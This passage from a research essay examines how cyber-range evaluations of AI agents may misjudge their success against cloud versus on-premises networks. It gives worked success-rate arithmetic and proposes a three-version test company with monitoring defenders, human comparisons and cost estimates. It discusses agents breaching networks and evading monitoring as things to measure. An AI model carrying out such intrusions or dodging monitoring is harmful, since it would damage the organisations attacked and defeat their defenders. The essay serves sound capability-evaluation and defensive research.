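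Zero Energy was also easier than a well-defended company network in ways unrelated to the cloud. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections for stored credentials because they didn't work well on simulated machines. The router setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result may therefore overstate the models' success even against companies that don't use the cloud.

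### An invented example

The numbers here are invented to show how large the error could be. Suppose 40% of an attacker's targets are on-premises and 60% are in the cloud, and an agent succeeds against 90% of the on-premises targets. If it succeeds against 30% of the cloud targets, its overall success rate is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%.

If it succeeds against 95% of the cloud targets, the overall rate is

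0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 93%.

Someone who relied on the on-premises score of 90% would be 36 points too high in the first case and 3 points too low in the second. More generally, let w be the share of targets that are on-premises, p the success rate there and c the success rate in the cloud. The overall rate differs from the on-premises score by

(1 − w)(c − p).

When a model's on-premises score p is high, it can overstate the model's overall success rate by much more than it can understate it. If p is 90%, a perfect cloud record would raise the overall rate by 6 points, while total failure in the cloud would lower it by 54. If p is 10%, a perfect cloud record would raise the rate by 54 points and total failure would lower it by 6. The best agents now solve the hardest on-premises range in every completed run, so the main risk is that their scores overstate their success elsewhere. A weak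 model's low score could be falsely reassuring, because the model might do better in the cloud.

An attack that has to cross from one environment to the other works differently, because the agent must succeed at each stage. Suppose it takes over the local network in 90% of attempts, gets from there into the cloud in 80% of the cases where it has done so, and then reaches the data in 30% of the cases where it has crossed. Its chance of completing the whole path is

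0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 22%.

If the agent's chance of success at the last stage is 95% instead of 30%, its chance of completing the whole attack is about 68%. In both cases, that chance can't exceed the on-premises score of 90%, because an agent that fails on the local network never gets to the cloud.

The calculation assumes a single path, but Storm-0501 had a second cloud directory to try. If an agent had two independent ways into the cloud, each with a 50% chance of working, it would get in 75% of the time. An agent could also skip the local network and start with a leaked cloud key, in which case its on-premises score wouldn't limit its chance of success.

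### A test that could decide the matter

Researchers could build the same fictional company three times, once on its own servers with Active Directory, once entirely in the cloud, and once as a hybrid with linked directories. Each version would have the same staff, documents and payroll data, and the agent would start with the same employee's stolen login and have the same goal. Comparing the agent's success rates across the three versions would show how much the environment matters.

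The weaknesses in cloud and on-premises versions of a range can't match exactly. The nearest on-premises equivalent of a public bucket is an open shared folder, but anyone on the internet can reach the bucket, while the folder is usually visible only from inside the network. Making them equally easy to reach would remove one of the differences the test is supposed to measure. It is better to give both versions the same simulated company and attacker's goal, and let each have the weaknesses typical of its environment.

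#### Planting weaknesses at realistic rates

The researchers could generate many copies of the company with weaknesses at the rates found in real organizations, rather than planting one complete path. If 1.5% of buckets were public, for example, a company with 200 buckets would have three public ones on average. Some copies would have no route to the payroll data, so an agent should fail on those. A graph search like Hu and Khurshid's could identify many of the copies that do have a route, and the researchers could report agents' success rate on those copies separately.

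Sampling each weakness independently would be a mistake, because weaknesses cluster in real companies. Security vendors could help by supplying real configurations with the names removed. Published data on hybrid identity are scarce, so researchers would have to try several plausible rates for those weaknesses.

Ghanem says that when software assembles a range from a stock of parts, the parts rarely form a coherent story in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals how another part of the network is arranged. Experts could write the simulated company's history and documents once, and the software could then vary only the settings.

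#### Defenders who can respond

Ghanem thinks the first thing to check is probably whether an agent can avoid being caught by monitoring. All three versions therefore need defenders who can act on an alarm. The Australian guidance recommends automated responses that are narrow, reversible and approved by staff in advance, such as suspending a single identity. Running each version with and without these responses would show whether monitoring activity logs stops agents as well as alarms on individual machines do.

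#### People for comparison

If agents do worse in the cloud version, that version may be harder for everyone. Suppose agents succeed in 90% of on-premises runs and 60% of cloud runs. If human experts drop from 80% to 50%, the agents' drop probably reflects the difficulty of the cloud version, whereas if the experts stay at 80%, the agents have a particular weakness in clouds. The experts should include both Windows and cloud specialists, because otherwise their own specialties would largely determine the result.

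A fair comparison also requires tools suited to each environment. Wiz reports that an agent's design and specialized tools affect results independently of the model, so a harness full of Windows tools would put the cloud version at a disadvantage. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* notes that hidden pieces of text give agents a clear endpoint and a reason to continue after partial progress, whereas real targets offer no such signal. Some runs should therefore have an open-ended goal, such as finding whatever would be most damaging to the company.

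#### What it would cost

Detecting a difference between 90% and 70% success, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, would take about 60 runs of each version, or 180 in total. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $30,000 in model fees. Human experts would cost far more. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours. At that rate, 180 attempts would take 3,600 hours, so the human comparison would probably have to be smaller and less precise.

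Building the company may take the most work. Tung and colleagues report that experts needed up to 30 person-months to create two attack paths for a three-day exercise on their training network. Their software cut this work from months to days, and participants rated its attack paths about as believable and challenging as those written by people. But the software finds paths through an existing network, so somebody would still have to build all three versions. Few people have the skills to do this, and Ghanem thinks they are probably right to put defending real systems first.

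Other researchers have tried parts of this design. Elsharkawy used matched pairs of runs in AWS to test a way of scoring risk rather than an attacker. Ghanem argues for building ranges that represent the systems people are worried about instead of substitutes. Neither proposes comparing three versions of one company. One company would not be enough, given how much agents' results varied across AgentCyberRange's eight networks. Building three versions each of a hospital, a bank and a software firm would make it possible to distinguish the effect of the cloud from the quirks of a single design.
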